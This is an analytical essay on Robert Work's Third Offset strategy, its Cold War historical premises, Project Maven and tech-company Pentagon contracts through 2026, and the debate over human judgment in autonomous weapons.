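# Robert Work, the Third Offset and Military AI Competition

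## Robert Work and the idea of an offset strategy

Robert O. Work (born 1953) is an American defence official and strategist who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-highest post in the Pentagon, from May 2014 to July 2017. In that post he led the Third Offset, an effort to restore the US military's conventional (non-nuclear) advantage over China and Russia, mainly through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy. He later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its final report in March 2021. The word "third" reflects an interpretation of the Cold War in which the United States twice used better technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. Work relied heavily on this interpretation, so his case for a third offset depends partly on whether it is correct.

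### Career

Work spent 27 years in the Marine Corps as an artillery officer and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank whose analysts argued that sensors, computer networks and precise weapons were transforming warfare. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the research organisation RAND, traces several of his later themes to CSBA. In the 1990s, CSBA staff had helped the Pentagon run war games in which unmanned vehicles featured prominently. The games were set in an unspecified year, "20XX", against a large opponent that resembled a rising China.

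Work became Under Secretary of the Navy, the service's number two civilian, in 2009. He told the Senate at his confirmation that the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies", and in office he kept pressing for more money for unmanned systems and advanced computing. In 2011 he asked whether the Navy could buy fewer F-35 fighters and more unmanned aircraft. He left in 2013 to head the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. There he and Brimley, the center's director of studies, set out their forecast of robotic warfare in *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014). A few months later he returned to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary of Defense.

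His jobs since then matter when weighing his views. According to RTX's *Robert O. Work*, he joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon in 2017, the year he left government, and moved to the board of RTX when Raytheon merged into it. RTX's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Patriot interceptors and AMRAAM air-to-air missiles among the company's products and reports a defence order backlog of $107 billion. A shareholder campaign letter, ICCR's *Vote No Against RTX Corporation RTX Governance Committee Robert Work* (2026), names him as chair of the board's governance committee. The company's 2026 ballot, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, also lists James Winnefeld, the admiral who was Work's main military ally in launching the Third Offset. In 2020 Work became chair of two other companies, Govini and SparkCognition Government Systems, which sell data analysis and AI to the government.

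Work therefore has a stake in what the Pentagon spends on guided weapons and AI, which matters when reading anything he has written since 2017. But that stake doesn't explain where the ideas came from, because the core of the argument was in print by January 2014, before he held any of these seats.

### Two Cold War offsets

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel an opponent's military strength with better technology and new ways of fighting, instead of matching it in numbers. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) stressed new ways of fighting as much as technology, which he called "never, never the final answer". The aim is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment afterwards.

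Work attributes the First Offset to President Eisenhower. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. Eisenhower thought that matching them would wreck the American economy. Miniaturisation allowed his administration to put small nuclear warheads on rockets, missiles and artillery shells instead, so that a smaller force could threaten to destroy an invading army. The extreme case was the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough to hand to a battalion commander, a prospect Work called scary.

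By the early 1970s the nuclear threat had lost its force. Soviet nuclear forces equalled American ones, so firing even a small warhead risked an exchange no president would want to start. The Soviets had also modernised their conventional army and planned to attack in successive waves at a single point. They were ready to lose the leading waves entirely, Work said, if the later ones got deep into NATO territory. Once there, they would be very hard to hit with nuclear weapons.

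In 1973 the Pentagon started the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program to look for another answer. Its members considered and rejected a new family of nuclear weapons. They studied how guided munitions (missiles, bombs and shells that steer themselves to a target) had performed in Vietnam and the Middle East, and recommended conventional weapons with "near zero miss".

Figures that Work and Brimley collected show the attraction. An unguided weapon misses by more the farther it travels, so an army has to fire many of them. In the Second World War, half of the bombs dropped from American aircraft could be expected to land more than 3,300 feet from the aim point. A guided weapon corrects its course on the way, so its accuracy is largely independent of range. Of 10,500 laser-guided bombs that US aircraft dropped in Southeast Asia in the year from February 1972, about half hit their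 targets directly and another 4,000 landed within 25 feet.

Long range is useless, however, without a way to find the target. A force finds and strikes targets through a battle network, which links sensors, command systems and weapons. Work and Brimley's early example is the British air defence of 1940, in which radar and human spotters reported over buried telephone cables to operations rooms, which directed fighters and guns. The fighters still fired unguided bullets. The planners of the 1970s wanted a similar network that used guided munitions.

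Assault Breaker tested the separate technologies together. CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), which Work wrote with his former aide Greg Grant, says that in 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, ordered its research agency DARPA to combine them, and that a small-scale demonstration followed in 1982. Work's 2015 speech puts the demonstration in 1977, before Perry had given the order. An airborne radar looked far behind the front for tank columns. A ground station turned the radar returns into target locations and passed them on in near-real time. Missiles and bombs then released smaller guided weapons over the tanks. The aim was to thin out the later waves before they reached NATO's defences.

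Soviet strategists took it very seriously. They called such systems "reconnaissance-strike complexes", and the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded that they could achieve effects close to those of tactical nuclear weapons. For Work, the central point of the Second Offset is that the Soviets came to doubt their plan would succeed, and that NATO achieved this without a major build-up of troops.

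The 1991 Gulf War then demonstrated the approach publicly. After five weeks of bombing, a US-led coalition routed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting, although guided weapons made up only 8 percent of what US forces fired.

### Why a third

Work's argument for a new offset starts from deterrence by denial. In 2015 he said that a country needs superior technology, along with units and doctrine that make use of it, to persuade another great power that an attack would fail. It also needs some way of showing the opponent that both are real. He wanted a clear lead because the opponents have nuclear weapons. If they see the conventional balance shifting in their favor, they may probe more boldly, and a resulting clash could escalate.

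Work then argued that the lead was disappearing. He said that at least two large states were spending heavily to reach rough parity with the United States in guided munitions, while American forces had spent 14 years focused on the Middle East. He pointed to Russian missile strikes on Syria from ships, submarines and bombers. He also cited Ukrainian commanders who reported coming under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of turning on a radio.

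These examples show that Russia had a working battle network and modern long-range weapons, but not whether it had reached parity with the United States. Gentile and colleagues take no position on that question, and describe the Chinese and Russian gains as something US defence planners perceived.

Geography also puts American forces at a disadvantage, because they have to cross an ocean before they can fight in Asia or Europe. Work described three problems: getting into a region where the opponent can match American missiles in range, accuracy and number; fighting there against equally advanced forces; and doing both under cyber and electronic attack. Even when the weapons are equal, the side already in place has the advantage because it can strike ports, airfields and ships as the other side arrives. Shooting the missiles down is too expensive to rely on in a long exchange. Work and Brimley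 assumed that each incoming ballistic missile would require two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each.

If all three premises hold, the United States needs a new advantage. I think this part of the argument is fairly strong, at least for a war close to China's coast, but it only establishes the need.

It does not show that AI can meet that need, or that the United States could keep a lead once it had one. Work acknowledged the first gap, saying that members of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's outside technical advisers, believed AI had reached a turning point "even though we are unable to scientifically prove it". The second gap is harder to close. Stealth and guided weapons came from government programmes that Washington could keep secret, whereas commercial firms now lead in computing and robotics and sell worldwide. One official told Gentile and colleagues that pulling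 ahead was nearly impossible if "the Chinese were in the car with us".

### How well the history holds up

"We've done this twice before," Work told his audience in 2015. "We know it works." But Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset rested on a view of history "that cannot be proven", because no Warsaw Pact army ever invaded Western Europe and so neither earlier offset was tested in the war it was designed for. Work and Grant concede that US forces never had to use the Second Offset against Soviet troops.

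Deterrence, though, depends on what the opponent believes, and the Soviet General Staff's own conclusions are evidence that the Second Offset strengthened it. Nobody can show that Moscow would have attacked otherwise. The First Offset has a weaker record. The US Army reorganised its divisions for nuclear battle in the 1950s but gave up the design by the early 1960s, and President Kennedy dropped Eisenhower's approach because it left too few choices short of nuclear war.

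The Gulf War is also less reliable evidence than it seems. Later researchers have stressed the Iraqi army's structural weakness and the coalition's leadership and logistics, and Iraq was a far weaker opponent than the one the Pentagon had designed the weapons to fight.

Gentile and colleagues call the numbered labels "ahistorical". Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset. Harold Brown, Defense Secretary in the late 1970s, did talk of offsetting the Soviet advantage in numbers, but the labels came later. Work took the idea from a video dated 22 January 2014, in which Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth aircraft, described an "offset strategy" that the country had used twice. *20YY*, which Work and Brimley published the same day, still referred to a single Cold War "technological offset strategy".

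Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told the RAND researchers that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped give people "permission to think outside the lines". Gentile and colleagues therefore treat its accuracy as irrelevant. That is fair if the purpose was to get a bureaucracy to change, but Work also offered the history as proof that offsets succeed, and for that purpose its accuracy matters a good deal.

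In 2014 Work was betting on machines that nobody had yet built, whereas the army doctrines of the Second Offset relied on technology that already existed or had been proven. Gentile and colleagues note that hypothetical technology was never central to those doctrines.

### The forecast in *20YY*

Work and Brimley described what those machines might be. They expected guided munitions to spread to many states and armed groups, which would make every battlefield deadlier. Advances in computing and robotics, most of them commercial, would make unmanned systems cheaper and better able to act alone. They left the date as "20YY" to avoid arguments over the year, but called the change "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when". They did not expect this change to make war cleaner or shorter.

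Much of their case was about money. Between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, the cost of each active-duty service member rose by 57 percent, and personnel's share of the Pentagon's base budget rose from 30 to 34 percent. They calculated that even if personnel costs grew more slowly, that share could reach 46 percent by 2021 under flat or falling budgets. Crewed ships and aircraft were also getting more expensive, because they needed stealth, longer reach or stronger defences to survive guided weapons. The result would be a smaller force, just as the size of the force was starting to matter again.

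Their solution was large swarms of cheap unmanned systems that commanders could accept losing. They admitted that some advanced unmanned aircraft might cost as much to buy as crewed ones, with the savings coming from training and operation. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for simple, expendable machines than for a robotic equivalent of a stealth fighter.

*20YY* is more cautious about autonomous weapons than its subtitle, *Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, might suggest. Such weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Work and Brimley noted that machines could already find and attack some kinds of target in uncluttered surroundings. Their example was Israel's Harpy, an unmanned aircraft that detects and attacks radars with no human oversight, and they wrote that the United States had nothing as autonomous. They read Directive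 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, as keeping a human in the loop for offensive lethal force, but they expected the number of cases requiring one to shrink over time.

They worried about accidents between rival machines. In September 2013, a Chinese military drone flew towards the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and Japan sent up fighters. They thought the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation would be high if both sides used autonomous systems.

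In the swarm they described, the machines jam and deceive enemy defences by themselves and report targets to human controllers, who authorise any lethal attack. They also valued swarms for reacting much faster than human operators can, but they did not explain how a force could keep that speed while its machines waited for human approval.

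## The Third Offset: pairing people with machines

Work offered a partial answer to the problem of speed in December 2015, in the CNAS speech that set out the Third Offset. He proposed that machines should react by themselves where a human would be too slow, mainly against incoming missiles and cyber attacks. Elsewhere, machines would help people decide and act faster. He divided the effort into five "building blocks", all of which relied on advances in AI and autonomy.

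### The five building blocks

Learning systems came first, and Work's example was electronic warfare. When an American jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, its crew could not counter it. They flew home, engineers reproduced the signal, and a countermeasure followed later. Two DARPA programmes, ARC and BLADE, aimed to work out a countermeasure during the same flight.

The second block, human-machine collaboration, uses machines to help people make better decisions. In the F-35 fighter, a computer combines information from every direction around the aircraft and displays it inside the pilot's helmet.

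The third, assisted human operations, covers equipment that makes a person more capable in combat. Work compared it to a car that beeps when the driver drifts out of lane, and he expected infantry to wear electronics and perhaps exoskeletons. He distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, which alter the body, and said the Pentagon still had to decide whether it was comfortable with those. In a public discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he gave the example of genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep, which he said the Pentagon was not pursuing.

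In human-machine combat teaming, people and unmanned systems carry out an operation together. The Army designed its Apache attack helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to work as a pair.

The last block was semi-autonomous weapons, linked to a network and hardened against cyber and electronic attack. Once activated, they engage only targets or specific target groups that a person has selected. The Pentagon was modifying its Small Diameter Bomb, for instance, to work without GPS. Later in the same speech, Work called this block "autonomous weapons", which is a different category with much looser human control.

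In collaboration, the machine provides information and a person makes the decision, while in teaming the machine acts alongside people by flying, searching, jamming or carrying weapons. One mission can involve both, as when a drone scouts ahead of a helicopter and onboard software sorts the drone's camera footage for the crew.

Little of this was new. The defence analyst Robert Haddick pointed out in *Is the U.S. Military’s Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?* (War on the Rocks) that a 2010 Air Force research plan had already discussed several of the five. Work added the idea of joining them through a single learning network.

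### Seven missiles

He illustrates the whole system with seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. If it detects something not in its stored library, it reports this over the network to a learning system, which proposes a response. The mission commander decides what to adjust and changes the missiles' software, which should make the next seven more effective.

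Human judgment adds little delay here because the commander makes decisions in the pause between salvos, not while a missile is in flight. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has no such pause.

The network is the weak point, because the report has to get through enemy jamming and the learning system has to draw the right lesson from what may be a single observation, which the enemy could have staged. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" within the Pentagon about whether it could perfect and protect such a network. USNI News reported that by October 2016 he expected networks to break up under attack and wanted to train forces to cope. Two months later he told the Brookings audience that an opponent could tamper with a learning system so that it learned the wrong things, and that he had asked the Defense Science Board to study the problem. A false lesson could make the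 second salvo worse than the first, which a failed link would not do.

### Does the pair beat the machine?

Work's case for keeping people at the centre was partly practical. He believed that a human and a machine together, often called a "centaur", would outperform either alone, and he cited chess as evidence. In 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2005, Work said, two amateurs with three personal computers defeated a field that included grandmasters and machines. Kasparov attributed their win to a better method of working with the computers, which fits Work's view that organisation matters as much as technology.

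Chess is now a poor example for Work. Engines have improved so much that even a grandmaster can rarely correct one, and a human partner adds little. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules let players consult engines, the great majority of games end in draws.

Experiments outside chess are not much more favorable to the centaur. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The combination usually beat the human alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Pairing tended to help when the human alone was better than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better.

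*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a medical trial, shows how this can happen. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, yet the doctors who could use it gained little.

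The evidence favours Work's modest claim that machines help people do better than they would unaided, but it doesn't support a general rule that adding a person improves on the machine alone. AI has become much stronger since these experiments, so it probably now outperforms people on more tasks.

War may still differ from chess, which has fixed rules and no hidden information, because an enemy conceals, deceives and does things that appear in no training data. Haddick thought Work could well be right that human adaptability would outweigh machine speed, but he objected that Work had announced the answer before testing it. He proposed that the Pentagon build an all-machine unit and test it against a human-machine team. That is the right experiment, but it would have to include jamming and deception to be of much use.

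Work recognized that a passive human adds nothing. He told the Brookings audience that commanders should treat the machine's output as options and then use their own experience. He said the Pentagon might as well "go automatic" if commanders were simply going to obey the machine.

### Panels, breakfasts and budgets

The Third Offset officially began in November 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative and put Work in charge. The initiative included a new Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, named after its 1973 predecessor, to look for technologies that could widen the American lead. Much of the program's work remains classified.

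Gentile and colleagues describe two groups at the centre of the effort. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the Pentagon, the armed services and the intelligence agencies every quarter. Work led it with O'Sullivan and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first Winnefeld and later General Paul Selva. The "Breakfast Club", made up mostly of colonels and civilians of similar rank, did the panel's staff work and met twice a month at 8:30 in the morning. One of Work's aides recalled that, at first, about a third of its members believed in the project, a third came under orders and a third were curious sceptics.

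The armed services resisted because officials feared that money for new technology would mean fewer brigades, squadrons and ships. Work and his allies therefore aimed for small successes. A new office in Silicon Valley, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, offered technology firms contracts in about 60 days. It found engineers who built small drones to enter buildings ahead of the Navy's SEAL commandos and map the rooms, a very small-scale example of combat teaming that led to a $1.5 million contract. Gentile and colleagues judge that none of the unit's projects amounted to the profound shift that the name Third Offset implied.

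Work told his CNAS audience that the 2017 budget was more likely to include $12 billion to $15 billion for the effort than $30 billion. The money would pay for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test whether the five blocks were sound. A year later he told the Brookings audience that the Pentagon had started many demonstrations without long-term money to sustain them. He presented this as a way of giving the next administration a choice, but it also made the projects easy to drop.

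### Project Maven and the Google dispute

In a memo of 26 April 2017, Work set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its stated task was to quickly turn the Pentagon's enormous volume of data into "actionable intelligence". It began as a demonstration using drone video from the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where there was more video than human analysts could watch, and later grew far beyond that. The project was collaboration in Work's terms, since the software picked out objects and people judged what they meant.

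Google supplied some of the AI. In spring 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the work, saying Google should not be in "the business of war". They argued that it could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer, and that military work would damage public trust in it and make recruitment harder. Google replied that its software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses. In June it said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

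Work criticised the employees publicly. He accepted that the analysis might contribute to a strike, but said it could also save American lives. He also objected to Google's AI research centre in China because he expected its results to reach the Chinese military. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made a similar complaint in 2019, Google answered that it was not working with the Chinese military and still worked with the Pentagon in other areas.

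The point about saving lives is serious, but it doesn't answer the employees' main objection, which was to their own part in choosing whom to attack. The complaint about China is weaker, because Google published much of its AI research openly and Chinese engineers could read it wherever the laboratory was. Gentile and colleagues note that a project meant to bring the Pentagon closer to commercial technology firms instead caused a rift with one of the most important.

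### Maven and the companies in 2026

Maven continued without Google. By 2022 the Pentagon was dividing it among several offices (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. A five-year contract was to extend the system to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

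The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the deputy secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme with its own place in the budget by the end of the fiscal year. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets were correctly identified, or how many the same forces would have hit without Maven.

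Stanley also said that the military was good at tactical uses of data but not yet good at connecting its supply chains for a long war. Maven is expanding into such work. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

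Google also reversed course in February 2025, when it dropped the pledge against weapons from its AI principles. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes an April 2026 agreement that lets the US military use Google's Gemini models in classified work. The agreement covers lawful military purposes but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The detailed terms were not public, so outsiders could not judge how firmly the exclusions bind the Pentagon. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*.

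Anthropic, another AI developer, had fought the Pentagon over the same two exclusions earlier in the year. It refused to drop them, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. Yet in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) uses contract records obtained through a lawsuit to show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The leading companies now argue with the Pentagon about particular uses of their models rather than whether to work with it at all.

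Some employees still object to the work itself. In June, Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a Google director had left over the contracts. In October, Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, recounts a failed campaign inside the company to stop the deal and reports that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". The principles have plainly changed since 2018, though Hassabis may be right if he meant the 2025 version.

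The protesters ended a contract in 2018 but have not ended one in 2026. One likely reason is that the Pentagon now has eight suppliers, so it would lose less if one refused.

### Whether the lead could last

In the best-known objection to the Third Offset, Hasik (2018) asked in *Beyond the Third Offset* whether the United States had any enduring advantage over China in AI, since both countries can use the same commercial technology. He argued that an offset requires investing in something the United States does well and China cannot do.

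Hasik went further and suggested that AI could help China more than the United States. If intelligent weapons become available to everyone, the ports, airbases and supply stockpiles that American forces need in Asia will be even more exposed. He preferred a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would exploit geography and need no technological leap.

Both earlier offsets had been cheaper than matching Soviet numbers, but Haddick complained that he could find no similar saving in Work's five blocks.

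Work conceded much of this in advance. "We shouldn't count on a lasting advantage," he said in 2015, adding that he did not mind fast followers as long as the United States was a fast leader. In October 2016, USNI News reported him as saying that the advantage might last only five years. His position is consistent, since a country can stay ahead through a series of short leads if it puts each new technology into service before rivals copy it. Maven went into use quickly, but almost nine years passed between Work's memo and the order to make it a permanent programme. Work had less of an answer to Hasik's point about exposed bases, because a faster battle network does not make a port harder to hit.

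### What remained after 2017

Work left in July 2017, and the organisation he had built did not last long. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018. The Breakfast Club also closed. The new Defense Secretary, James Mattis, accepted many of the ideas but saw the Third Offset as a way of getting new capabilities, not as a strategy.

Gentile and colleagues proposed three tests of the Third Offset's success. The first was whether it offset Chinese and Russian military strength. They considered it too early to say, though they noted that it produced no capabilities that did so while it lasted. The other two were whether the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted its main principles and whether it improved cooperation between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. They judged that it passed both.

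Only the first test concerns Work's reason for proposing the effort. The second has good support, because the 2018 strategy named China and Russia as competitors and prioritized AI and autonomy. But the researchers admit they cannot prove a direct link, and much of their evidence comes from people who had worked on the Third Offset. Their verdict on Silicon Valley looked generous in 2021, so soon after Google's withdrawal. It seems more accurate now, although Pentagon pressure and the companies' own commercial interests may explain the change just as well as anything Work began.

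Work was satisfied, telling the RAND researchers in 2019 that the 2018 strategy was essentially the Third Offset. He also saw its influence in multidomain operations, the military's plans for fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. Selva was less confident. He warned that the ideas were in a strategy document but had not become established more widely, and that the next defense secretary to write one might leave them out.

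## Human judgment and autonomous weapons

In 2014 Work and Brimley read Directive 3000.09 as keeping a human in the loop for offensive lethal force. Work reversed that reading in his 2021 CNAS paper, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, which says that the directive does not require a person to approve or watch every step and that demanding this would be a mistake. In his account, the human decision that starts the attack is what counts. This removes the wait for approval that would have slowed the swarms of *20YY*, but it makes a great deal depend on a single decision.

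### Sorting the weapons

Work takes his definitions from the directive. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects the target or target group before activating it, and autonomous if not. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but an operator watches and can override it. Work's examples of supervised weapons are the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defences, which have automatic modes for raids too large for their crews to handle.

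The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a borderline case of a semi-autonomous weapon. It glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle, without a person choosing which one. Work still classes the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group, and the directive expressly allows for groups.

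CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the United States fielded in 1979, was far more autonomous. It was anchored to the ocean floor, where it detected submarines by sound and filtered out surface ships. In a war, it would have released a torpedo at a Soviet submarine without further instruction. It functioned as an autonomous weapon, but the directive excludes mines and therefore doesn't classify it as one.

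LOCAAS was a small loitering weapon, developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high and never fielded it. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

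The CBU-105 and LOCAAS both select their own target vehicles. They fall into different categories because the CBU-105's operator knows that a group of tanks is in a particular place, while the LOCAAS's operator knows only that launchers may be somewhere in a large box. A commander could blur this distinction by calling "the launchers in this box" a specific target group, since the definition doesn't say how close together the targets have to be. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that policy alone keeps some weapons in the semi-autonomous category.

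In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue for replacing the yes-or-no test with the question of how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. This approach fits Work's own examples better than his categories do.

### The seven principles

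Work offered his principles as a supplement to the directive, which he thought said too little about the link between a decision to use a weapon and what the weapon then does. In condensed form, they are:

1. A responsible human chain of command guides and oversees every use of these weapons.
2. Only people may decide to start a kill chain (the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it) that could cost lives. This includes the decision to activate an autonomous weapon.
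3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon needs enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including any noncombatants, to judge whether the attack is lawful.
5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone, within authorised limits that include space and time.
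6. If the weapon's choice of target follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, that decision satisfies the standard of appropriate human judgment. Supervision of the later steps is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is not behaving as expected, and must investigate any unintended attack on noncombatants.

The first three are widely accepted. In 2019 the states in the United Nations talks on these weapons agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. The main dispute is over the sixth.

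### How far one decision can reach

Work uses the CBU-105 bomb to defend the sixth principle. Its skeets attack within seconds of release, so requiring human approval for each would take 40 operators per bomb, a standard that nobody applies to unguided weapons. He adds that such a rule could push commanders back to less precise weapons and so harm more civilians. The argument is convincing for this bomb because little can change in a few seconds within the area it covers, about 1,500 by 500 feet.

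LOCAAS could search an area about 2,300 times larger. Launching one would satisfy the sixth principle as written, because an officer would have deliberately ordered a lawful attack on missile launchers. Yet Work cites the decision not to field LOCAAS as evidence of the Pentagon's caution. If that decision was right, autonomous weapons must have to meet some standard beyond the sixth principle.

The risk of striking the wrong target depends on how many things the weapon could mistake for a target, so the size of the search area and the length of the search don't determine it by themselves. CAPTOR was built to lie in wait, but Work rates its risk as extremely low because the deep sea contains no civilian objects and friendly submarines would have known to avoid the minefields. Suppose instead that a weapon searching over land wrongly matches one truck in every thousand, and that these errors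 are independent. The chance of at least one false match among *n* trucks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 percent for 10 trucks and 63 percent for 1,000. A larger area or a longer search means more trucks, and a longer search also gives people time to move into the area after the commander last looked at it.

The fourth principle could supply a limit, because a commander who doesn't know who is in the search area can hardly judge whether an attack there is lawful. A strict reading would rule out most long searches over populated ground. But Work doesn't say how much information is enough, and he suggests no figures for the fifth principle's limits on space and time. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time frame and, since the 2023 revision, a geographic area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for instructions. This leaves a similar gap,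 because a commander who intends a wide search can easily meet the rule.

Work's opponents propose a different standard, "meaningful human control". The term has no agreed definition, but it generally means that human control must continue after launch, through supervision or tight limits on what the weapon can do. Work objects mainly to requiring supervision. He quotes a 2019 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that calls supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements", which would be hard for the CBU-105 to meet.

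The fuller position that the ICRC published in May 2021, a few weeks after Work's paper, is harder for him to dismiss. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For all others, it wants human supervision and limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. It would also mostly confine them to places without civilians. These limits specify what Work's fourth and fifth principles leave open, and he could accept many of them without giving up his point about the 40 skeets.

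### The directive and the ethics principles

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon. As Lawfare explains, it sets out when a highly autonomous system needs an extra senior review. Developers must also test weapons under realistic conditions and obtain a legal review.

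The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revision grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials, a working group and paragraphs of ethical principles, but no major new limits. The Pentagon's notice, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged.

The ethical principles date from February 2020, when the Pentagon said its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Work presents his own list as building on them. "Governable" fits awkwardly with that list, however, because it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour, and Work rejects a blanket requirement for this. Nobody can call back a skeet, or a LOCAAS without a data link. His seventh principle might require a faulty type of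 weapon to be withdrawn from service. If that is enough to make a system governable, the two positions are compatible, but withdrawal would not protect people the weapon had already hit.

### The case against a ban

Work has been scathing about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’*, he says its members would sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian deaths "on the off chance" that such a weapon might one day exist.

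Work's argument begins with human error. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses examined more than 1,000 incidents in Afghanistan that killed or injured civilians. In half of them, the person deciding whether to fire had mistaken civilians for a lawful target, so misidentification was plainly a major cause. Work restates this finding as about half of all US-caused civilian casualties, which is a different measure because some incidents harm far more people than others.

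Work observes that people made most of these mistakes. This is very weak evidence of whether machines would do better, because people were making nearly all of the decisions. A fair comparison would use the error rates of people and machines in similar conditions.

Work expects AI to make fewer such errors in air defence and air combat, but he warns that it is brittle in unfamiliar circumstances. The errors in Afghanistan were failures to tell civilians from fighters, which is a different and probably harder problem than telling one aircraft from another. AI could also reduce these errors by warning a human operator that a target may be civilian, without selecting any targets itself.

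Even in air defence, the record is mixed. Work cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. He blames the overloaded human commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. This is plausible because the ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

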